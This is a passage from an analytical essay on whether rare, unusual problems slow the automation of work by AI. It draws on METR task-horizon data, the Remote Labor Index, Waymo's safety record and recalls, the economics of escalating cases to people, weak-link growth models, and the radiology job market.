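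The survey is more informative about common problems. In late 2025, the best models still gave unusable answers to almost three in ten typical 90-minute tasks, even with all the information in front of them. Rare problems can't explain those failures. The newest models probably fail less often, but an employer using the models in the survey would have worried first about ordinary cases.

### Messy tasks

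METR's messiness ratings are somewhat better evidence about unusual work, because two of the factors, novelty and a changing environment, are common in rare problems. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. This resembles the survey's finding that newer models made similar gains on long and short tasks.

However, the tasks covered only a narrow range of messiness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program marks every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves working with or competing against another agent. Few require the model to use a limited resource well, and few penalize a single mistake. The clerk's letter to a bankrupt supplier's administrator differs from METR's tasks in at least three of these ways, because no program can mark it, the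 administrator has their own interests, and a careless admission can't be taken back.

Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. That seems too strong, because if messiness sharply slowed progress, METR should have seen some difference in progress between its cleaner and messier tasks, even though the range was narrow. But METR itself wrote in 2025 that the link between its results and real-world impact was unclear. AI systems at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that a large gap remains.

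### Running out of hard tasks

The suite also became too easy. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and leading models could already do many of them. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If the model completes nearly everything, a success curve that drops at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that drops at 60.

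Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The estimate was therefore too imprecise to show whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

Kinniment and colleagues addressed both problems in METR's November 2026 report, whose title describes models' capabilities as "getting harder to measure". They extended the scale with longer tasks and added more open-ended ones that call for judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations and to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at the scoring. Scoring one argument need not take long, so this weakness may have little to do with task length. Computer scientist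 Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the poor results, but said that understanding them would take much more work.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more. A model can't reach the top of this scale, since there is always more to improve. In a first trial, on a project to speed up the training of a small language model, the estimates for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

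### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete paid projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each.

An agent does the whole project by itself. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, so an agent gets no credit for doing only most of a project well.

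Manus was the best agent at the launch in October 2025. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives its score and those of two well-known models, and The Decoder gives later scores.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| Manus | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the Fable 5 result to July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase came from better software around the models. The newest results used stronger agent scaffolding, according to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reproduces the center's announcement.

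The index's launch scores are hard to reconcile with the survey if length makes work difficult. The survey's fitted curve puts the success rate of the best models of late 2025 at about 63% on a 25-hour task. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the index's freelance projects, which average that length. The index sets a higher standard, since survey answers only had to be usable. Its projects also require agents to produce things such as 3D models and videos, and every part has to be good enough.

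But progress since then has been fast. Between October and July the odds of success on a project rose about 7.5-fold, while the survey's odds rose only about 1.5-fold a year. A score that depends on many parts can rise steeply when each part improves modestly. Suppose a project has 20 parts, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. An agent that gets 83% of parts right will complete 2.5% of projects, and one that gets 91% right will complete about 16%. Halving the errors on individual parts would then be enough to produce the rise in the index.

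By the same arithmetic, rare problems affect whole projects more than separate tasks. If the frequencies of different kinds of part follow a power law with exponent −1.5, an agent that handles the 1,000 most common kinds perfectly and fails on all others would fail on 2.4% of parts but nearly 40% of projects. With an exponent of −2, it would fail on about 1% of projects.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could do a digital professional's whole job, because the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained. The client has already decided what they want and supplied the materials, so the agent never faces some unusual problems. A score of 16% is too low to show how much the remaining unusual problems matter, because most of the failures could still come from common parts of the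 work. If scores rose quickly and then stalled near 60%, rare parts would be one plausible reason.

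## Can rare failures be fixed one at a time? The evidence from driverless cars

A driverless car on a public street has to handle the rare problems that most benchmarks leave out. Companies have spent well over a decade finding and fixing their cars' failures, so driving is a good test of how far that method can go. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that the method isn't enough, because it removes the frequent failures but leaves a vast number of rare ones, each different from the others.

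### The fire insurer and the trillion corner cases

Wentworth starts with a fire insurance company that takes in $2.5 million a month. It pays around $5 million in claims about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. In general, it pays N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent similar ones, and within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of all fires. Wentworth calculates that its expected profit was minus infinity at the start and still is, because the infinite expected loss comes from the rarest and largest fires. He thinks prevention may even make things worse, since the smaller disasters served as warnings.

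Whether the expected loss is infinite depends on what the frequencies mean. Wentworth treats them as a density, so losses between N and N + 1 million dollars come once every N^1.5 months. These losses cost about N × N^(−1.5) = N^(−0.5) million dollars a month on average, and the sum of N^(−0.5) over all N grows without limit. But the frequencies could also mean that losses of at least N million dollars come once every N^1.5 months. If every month brings at least $1 million in claims, the average in millions of dollars is then

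1 + ∫₁^∞ N^(−1.5) dN = 3

The company would still lose money at first, but preventing every loss of up to $25 million would cut its average claims from $3 million a month to $0.6 million and make it very profitable. A commenter under the essay adds that an insurer can't lose more than the value of the buildings it covers. That limit makes the average claims finite under either reading, although under the first they would still far exceed the company's revenue.

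Wentworth's argument about cars holds even if the loss is finite. Suppose a car has 100 subsystems and any six of them can interact to cause a problem. He counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong. If 30% of the car's problems are like this, he argues, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them as they come up and make almost no progress.

The trillion counts each set of six subsystems once for every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion different sets, which is still far too many to fix individually. But another commenter objects that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that a car's real failures are more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

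Whether failures can be fixed one at a time depends more on how common each kind is than on the number of combinations. If all 1.2 billion kinds were equally common, fixing 1,000 of them would prevent less than one failure in a million. If their frequencies followed a power law with exponent −1.5, fixing the 1,000 most common would prevent 97.6% of failures. Wentworth's conclusion requires a distribution close to the first, and counting combinations can't show which distribution the failures of real cars follow.

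### How rare do failures have to be?

The main reply in the discussion comes from a commenter who argues that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold. In the commenter's example, a product might win 1% of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1%, half at 0.01% and nearly all of it at 0.001%. Early sales also pay for further improvements. The commenter agrees that the threshold is often much lower than people expect, but it differs between fields, and in some, ordinary testing can reach it. Big technology companies, for example, release software with bugs, fix problems as they come up and still make a great deal of money.

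Wentworth accepts that their software is valuable despite being full of bugs, but he replies that lawsuits would have closed the companies years ago if even one in a hundred of those bugs had killed somebody. He also gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, where in August 2012 someone accidentally connected a testing program that generated random orders to the real stock market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then it had already lost enough money to ruin it.

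Wentworth also concedes that most long-tail problems, unlike the insurer's giant fires, come from many unrelated rare events. Each has limited consequences, but together they happen often enough to be serious. (He makes an exception for catastrophes that threaten humanity.) This version of the argument is easier to test, because a company can measure the total failure rate and see whether it falls.

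### Measuring rare failures

Measuring a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Suppose each mile carries a chance p of a fatal crash, independently of other miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. So if a car has driven n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its rate of fatal crashes per mile is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

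Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root, and at the human rate that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

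Human drivers set a high standard for driverless cars. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), alyssavance assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which implies about one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. Commenters reply that very few of those decisions are a matter of life and death, because drivers can correct most mistakes before those mistakes cause harm. Engineers have also spent a century designing roads and cars so that mistakes do less harm. The estimate is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so rested, attentive drivers do much better.

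It can also take a long time to find out whether a repair has worked. If a fault occurs once in 50 million miles, a company must drive 150 million miles without seeing it to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. At 4 million miles a week, that takes about 37 weeks, and by then engineers will probably have changed the software again.

### The march of nines

Driverless cars performed well in demonstrations decades before they carried paying passengers. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The ride was nearly perfect, and he thought the technology was almost ready. In 2018 Waymo announced deals with Jaguar and Chrysler for up to 82,000 vehicles, but in 2025 it had about 2,000 in service. Other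 companies gave up, including General Motors, which closed its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024.

Karpathy calls what happened in between a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Reaching 99% adds the second, and 99.9% the third. He thinks each nine takes about the same amount of work. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that his team at Tesla had gone through perhaps two or three nines in five years.

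Fixing failures one kind at a time should be even slower than this. By the same arithmetic as for models that learn separate skills, cutting the failure rate to a tenth would take about 1,000 times as many miles of driving if the frequencies of different kinds of failure follow a power law with exponent −1.5, and about 100 times as many if the exponent is −2. If each nine really takes the same amount of work, companies must be doing something better than fixing one kind of failure at a time. Perhaps a single improvement often fixes many kinds.

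Pooling experience helps a fleet find rare problems, as it would help many copies of an AI clerk. Waymo's cars cover about 600,000 miles every day, as far as someone drives in 50 years at 12,000 miles a year.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on board. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

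| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The reductions differ mostly because human drivers had 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 2.5 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate was between 0.5 and 0.9 in every city.

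Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and published the data so that others could check it. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles and is now 95%, so the record has not got worse as the fleet has grown.

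Human crash figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figures for this when it compares all injury crashes but not when it compares serious ones, which if anything makes human drivers look safer. A bigger limitation is that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), and the comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo's cars had only three serious crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The data can't show whether Waymo reduces deaths, because only about three would be expected with average human drivers over this distance.

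The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on these streets, but weaker evidence that they handle rare problems well. Many human crashes happen in ordinary situations because the driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car without these problems could crash far less often than people do while still handling unusual situations worse. Commenters on alyssavance's post raise this possibility, and one adds that people and AI systems may crash for different reasons.

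The cars also get help from people. For example, when a Waymo car can't determine which lane to take, it can stop and send a request to a remote worker, who chooses a lane or draws a path, but the car still does the driving. Karpathy suspects that driverless cars depend on remote staff more than passengers realise, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. The low crash rate therefore depends on both the cars and the staff, and the share of trips that need no human help must be lower than one would infer from the crash figures alone.

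### Fixes that failed and fixes that may hold

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove on. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

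Waymo says it has improved the software considerably and has had no citations since March 2026. By the rule of three, about eight months without a citation doesn't rule out a continuing rate of roughly one every eleven weeks, and schools were closed for part of that time. At least one of the incidents involved human error. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a bus in January, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were there. Teaching the car to recognise buses better would not have prevented this.

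Closed freeway lanes proved harder. In April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix ignored a sign closing a ramp and entered a construction zone. Others followed, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall of this kind usually means a software update. The problem came back in the autumn, with eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate case, a Waymo car tried to use the shoulder to overtake police who were driving slowly across the freeway to hold back traffic.

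California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Its new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a proper fix and keeping the cars off freeways.

These cases support part of Wentworth's argument. The closed-lane failures involved a sign at a ramp, a row of cones and a line of slow police cars, which look nothing alike. A fix for one may not help with the others, so there may be many more kinds of failure than recalls. However, the eleven autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If the fleet was still driving about 4 million miles a week, they happened about once every 2 million miles, counting miles on all roads.

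Another fault appears to have been easier to correct. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision. Waymo had updated the software by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A company can change how all its cars drive within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. But an unusual combination of events had hidden the officer from view, and it may be a long time before a similar one shows whether the update works.

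People often get through situations they have never seen by being careful. A commenter on alyssavance's post says he slows down when he sees something on the road he doesn't understand. This one habit covers many rare problems. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep. According to Head Topics, it slowed down but drove in anyway. In response, Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service area while it worked on a fix.

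Stopping isn't always safe either. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo had to suspend its service, and staff retrieved at least 63 cars by hand. Human drivers also get confused at dark junctions, but they don't all make the same mistake. Cars that run the same software can all fail at once, just when they all need a remote worker.

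### What carries over to other AI systems

Waymo's experience fits the threshold argument better than it fits Wentworth's original claim. The company still finds new failures, and some of its fixes have not worked. Yet on the city streets where it operates, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which has been enough for a commercial service. On freeways, the same cars failed to meet a different threshold. California's regulator judged that their repeated entry into construction zones was an imminent hazard, even though nobody had been hurt.

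Most work doesn't need so many nines. If the clerk's AI system pays one bill in 10,000 to the wrong supplier, the company can usually get the money back. But a driverless car that had a serious crash on one trip in 10,000 would be a disaster. Failures may matter even less in AI research, which a later section discusses. Writing production software is one exception. Karpathy compares it with driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

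A car also has very little time to get help from a person. At 60 miles an hour it travels about 27 metres a second, so it has to make most decisions itself or stay off the road. The clerk's system could set aside a strange letter until somebody had time to read it. Handing work to people in this way reduces the value of automation, sometimes by a lot, but it lets an employer use a system that would be far too unreliable for driving.

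In other ways, driving is easier than most work. Thousands of cars do the same job every day, and crashes are easy to detect. Cars can also record human drivers doing the task correctly, which gives the software many examples to learn from. An AI system that handles one company's accounts encounters far fewer odd cases and gets slower feedback on its mistakes. Progress on rare problems could therefore be slower in an office than on the road, even though office work needs fewer nines of reliability.

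The twelve years between Karpathy's ride and a fleet of about 4,500 cars are a poor guide to how long other fields will take. For most of that time, developers didn't have today's general AI models. Waymo has also combined machine learning with rules written by experts, used simulation to practise rare situations and, more recently, drawn on large general models, so we can't tell from its record how well fixing one failure at a time would work alone. If general models caused much of the recent improvement, AI systems in other fields could start with those models and need fewer years of fixing individual failures.

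## How much of the value of automation depends on the rare cases?

John Wentworth, who doubts that engineers can fix a car's failures one at a time, ran into a similar problem at a mortgage start-up that wanted to automate loan approvals. The company estimated that software could handle at least 90% of the conditions that loans had to meet, weighted by how often each came up, and this was about right. But most loans had something unusual about them, such as alimony, income from a side job, a roof still under repair, or an ex-spouse's name on the title. None of these was very common, but together they meant that a person still had to work on most loans, so the company couldn't give customers a real answer on the spot. Wentworth thinks that most of the value of automation disappeared once a loan needed a person at all.

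Suppose a loan has 30 conditions and software has a 98% chance of handling each one, independently of the others. The chance that it handles all 30 is then 0.98^30, or about 55%.

| Conditions that software handles | Loans that need no person | Conditions per loan left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 3 |
| 98% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 |

Going from 98% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement, but it frees another 42 loans in every 100 from human work. It also means cutting the failures to a twentieth. Software that learned each kind of condition separately would have to learn 400 times as many kinds with a power of −1.5, or 20 times as many with −2. (Real loans would do somewhat better than the table, because oddities cluster. A divorce can bring both the alimony and the ex-spouse on the title.)

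The lender's savings depend on how it passes the odd cases to a person. At 90%, it saves about 90% of the labour if that person can deal with three odd conditions and ignore the other 27, but about 4% if they have to go through the whole application first.

### When a hand-off is expensive

When one person can't usefully look after many cases at once, Wentworth expects most of the value of automation to come from handling the rare ones. One obstacle is that the person may have to step in quickly. He guesses that a car that needed a driver to prevent an accident on one trip in 100 would be worth less than 10% of a fully driverless one, and perhaps less than 1%, because the driver would have to stay in the car for the other 99 trips. The mortgage company had more time to respond than a driver would, but its customers wanted an immediate answer.

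The other reason is that a person may have to understand the whole application to settle one condition, because whether a borrower needs a particular document can depend on which others are in the file. Understanding the application was most of the work in the first place. A lender could avoid this by turning away unusual loans, but Wentworth's company would have turned away most of its customers.

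A commenter on his essay adds that people who seldom have to step in get little practice, and may do badly in the rare, important cases where they are needed.

Hand-offs in the middle of a process can also be worse than hand-offs at the end. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. In this model, a firm might do better by giving AI a step that a person is relatively better at, presumably because a person in the middle would break the chain. Gains from better AI are therefore non-linear. An improvement that lets AI take over the only human step between two chains could be worth much more than that step's share of the work.

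### When a hand-off is cheap

The clerk's unusual bills can usually wait, and most can be understood without other context, so even a fairly unreliable system is useful if it refers the right cases to a person.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a rule for this. If handing over a case costs L in human time, a mistake costs W, and the system has a chance p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × W on average. The system should therefore hand over the case whenever

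p < 1 − L/W

If a person's check costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $500, the system should pay a bill only when the payment is at least 99% likely to be right. If a wrong payment costs $50, 90% is enough. The rule requires an accurate estimate of this probability, and the paper proves that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. Rare problems that look ordinary, such as the two suppliers with the same name, are a likely source of such errors.

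A firm can also choose how much to rely on human time and how much on repeated attempts by the AI. One practitioner who works with AI agents argues that once a firm has found the cheapest mix of the two, greater reliability moves a few more cases from people to machines but no longer brings a sudden jump in value. On this view, many problems that come up once in 100 or 1,000 hours of work aren't worth automating.

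Suppose a person does a task for $50, one AI attempt costs $1, and a program checks the result for free. Suppose also that difficulty varies as in the earlier example of repeated attempts, where one attempt succeeds 23% of the time on average. After k failures, the next attempt has a 0.3/(k + 1.3) chance of success. The firm should keep trying as long as that chance is above $1/$50, or 2%, so it should give up after 14 failed attempts.

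| Attempts allowed | Average attempts made | Tasks handed to a person | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | $50 |
| 1 | 1 | 77% | $39 |
| 14 | 7.8 | 40% | $28 |
| 100 | 32 | 22% | $43 |
| 1,000 | 161 | 11% | $167 |

The cheapest arrangement leaves 40% of the tasks to people. A firm that automated almost everything would pay more than three times what it paid before it had AI. If the price of an attempt fell to 10 cents, the best limit on attempts would rise to 149, people would do 20% of the tasks, and the average cost would be $14. There is no particular level of reliability at which the results change abruptly.

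These savings depend heavily on checking being free. If each attempt cost $5 for a person to check, the firm should stop after two attempts, and the average cost would be $44, hardly better than using no AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this will become the general pattern, because computing power makes automation cheaper while human checking stays expensive, especially where experts are scarce and feedback is slow. The paper predicts that firms will be under pressure to use unverified AI work rather than wait for checkers, so mistakes in unusual cases will accumulate unnoticed.

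*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of making a system more accurate. The researchers measured how computer vision models improved with more data, training and size, and found that each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. They combined this with a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work has to be in 420 visual tasks across 263 occupations. It was often cheapest to stop well short of full automation and leave the rest to people. A single firm would find it worth automating only about 11% of the work, measured by wages, and most of the saving would come from partial automation.

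Sharing a system between firms changes the result a good deal. When all the firms doing a task can use one system, the development cost per firm is small, so more tasks become worth automating, and the systems that firms adopt usually do the large majority of the task. Like pooled experience, sharing a system helps only with rare problems that many firms have in common.

Li and colleagues assume that people spend less time as the AI leaves less uncertainty for them to resolve. That is reasonable for many visual checks, but the assumption failed at the mortgage company, where people had to read the whole file to resolve even a little remaining uncertainty.

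### The speed limit

The share of work left to people also limits how much automation can speed up a whole economy. If machines do a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, the work takes 1 − s of its original time, so it goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating 90% allows at most 10 times the speed, 95% allows 20 times, and 99% allows 100 times, so going from 95% to 99% raises the limit by more than automating the first 95% does.

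But s has to be the share of human time that automation removes, not the share of cases that a machine can handle. If software handles 98% of loan conditions and handing the rest to a person adds almost no work, 2% of the labour remains, so each worker could process up to 50 times as many loans. If every loan with a condition the software can't handle needs a full human review, 45% of the labour remains and the limit is 2.2 times as many loans.

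This calculation also assumes that the job always needs the same mix of work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, the proportions are fixed, as with cars and steering wheels. When it is 1 or more, enough of one kind can in principle make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, which makes every task a "weak link" that can hold back the rest. They point out that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect such a fall if computing can't easily replace the things it works with.

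If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gain from automation depends heavily on the assumed elasticity, σ. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less if it is 0.3. Automating half of all labour, their rough allowance for cognitive work, would add less than a fifth to output at σ = 0.3 and half at 0.5. It would more than triple output at 0.75, and the gain would be infinite at 1.

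At σ = 0.5 the formula is the speed limit, 1/(1 − s). At lower values it gives a much smaller gain, partly because it assumes that "nothing else changes", so people whose tasks machines have taken over can't help with the others. Jones and Tonetti also give a formula, with exponent 1/(1 − σ), for an economy where workers are spread over fewer and fewer tasks. The table compares these results for an economy of equally important tasks, all done by hand at the start.

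| Tasks automated | Simple speed limit | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The last column assumes that anybody can do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them. That's doubtful if those tasks are the unusual part of each profession, which people often learn only after years of dealing with the usual part. The true value is presumably between the values in the last two columns, which is a very wide range.

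### Weak links over time

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up the discovery of new ideas as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth over those decades is almost the same whether people keep doing 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually take over all of them. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The last few tasks then become decisive within a few decades, because incomes become infinite before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

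Their estimate of past automation is weak. They asked an OpenAI research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken over each one, a measurement they call "heroic". The tasks are also broad, such as teaching a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated house. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so it cannot directly represent a machine that handles the ordinary cases but needs help with the rare ones. Rare problems could enter the model only as a delay before machines can take over a task.

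Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. The two groups also disagree about when automation will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 and reports 13% for Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner.

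The O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, also makes tasks depend on each other. It multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task can ruin a product however well the others are done. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

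Suppose a product requires five tasks, and its value is $1,000 multiplied by the quality of each task. If workers do every task at 90% quality, raising one task to 95% adds $33. If machines do the other four at 99%, the same improvement adds $48. Better work on the human task is now worth more, which is how wages can rise under partial automation. The model also implies that firms may automate several tasks at once after a long period of automating none, even if the machines improve smoothly. These results depend on the assumption that task qualities multiply. If brilliant work on one task could make up for poor work on another, a machine's rare failures would matter less.

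*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn tasks from data. It finds that the share of tasks left to people falls only as a power of time, even when machines eventually take over every task. If the power were −1, an economy that took 10 years to get the share down to 10% would need 100 years in total to reach 1%. But growth in the model is still explosive once capital can accumulate. A slow decline in the human share therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, and Jones and Tonetti's results partly reflect how they expect machines to improve.

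### Does AI have to automate everything?

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that AI could dramatically accelerate science and technology this century. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he concedes that this needs extreme levels of automation. If AI could do only 99% of what scientific progress requires, the other 1% might make growth far slower. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or be able to run them but have to wait for a regulator's approval. He allows for people to keep some tasks, but only a small, limited set.

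He replies that automation needn't cover the whole economy and could leave out kindergartens, for example. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these could supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of themselves.

This reduces the number of industries that matter, but not the number of odd cases within each one. Mines and chip factories have odd cases too, and a stoppage at either would hold up the rest of the loop. But a narrower set of activities would let developers concentrate their effort, and factories can often redesign the work to avoid odd cases, whereas a mortgage lender can't change its customers' circumstances. Karnofsky says he hasn't shown convincingly that such a loop would avoid bottlenecks.

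AI could do harm without anything close to full automation. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's large benefits but may bring its risks forward, because someone could do great damage by breaking a single link. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system.

### Ten years of predictions about radiologists

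Radiology looked like an easy profession to automate. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. A year later researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

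Hinton's ten years have passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, and 1,470 of them had been open for over 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* adds that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis.

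Rare cases could explain part of this. CheXNet's result concerned one disease, while a radiologist looking for pneumonia is also expected to notice a tumour or a broken rib. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's essay, counts over 700 AI models that the American regulator has cleared for radiology. That count doesn't measure what share of possible findings the models cover, since many may look for the same few common diseases. The models' accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a different hospital uses them, and only 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2025.

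But there are simpler explanations. Radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images, so by the speed-limit formula, even a perfect and instant image reader would let each do at most 56% more work. Rising demand has taken up a good part of that potential gain. Caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. Higher pay alongside more automation is also consistent with Gans and Goldfarb's model, though a shortage of radiologists would have the same effect.

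The software could still improve a great deal. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares health-care AI to driverless cars in about 2010, when each car needed more people than an ordinary one. However, Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. They would still require that physician even if a model never missed the rarest disease, so American employment figures can't show how much the rare cases matter. A country that allowed software to issue reports without a physician's signature would be a better test.

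## How far do rare problems hold up the automation of AI research?

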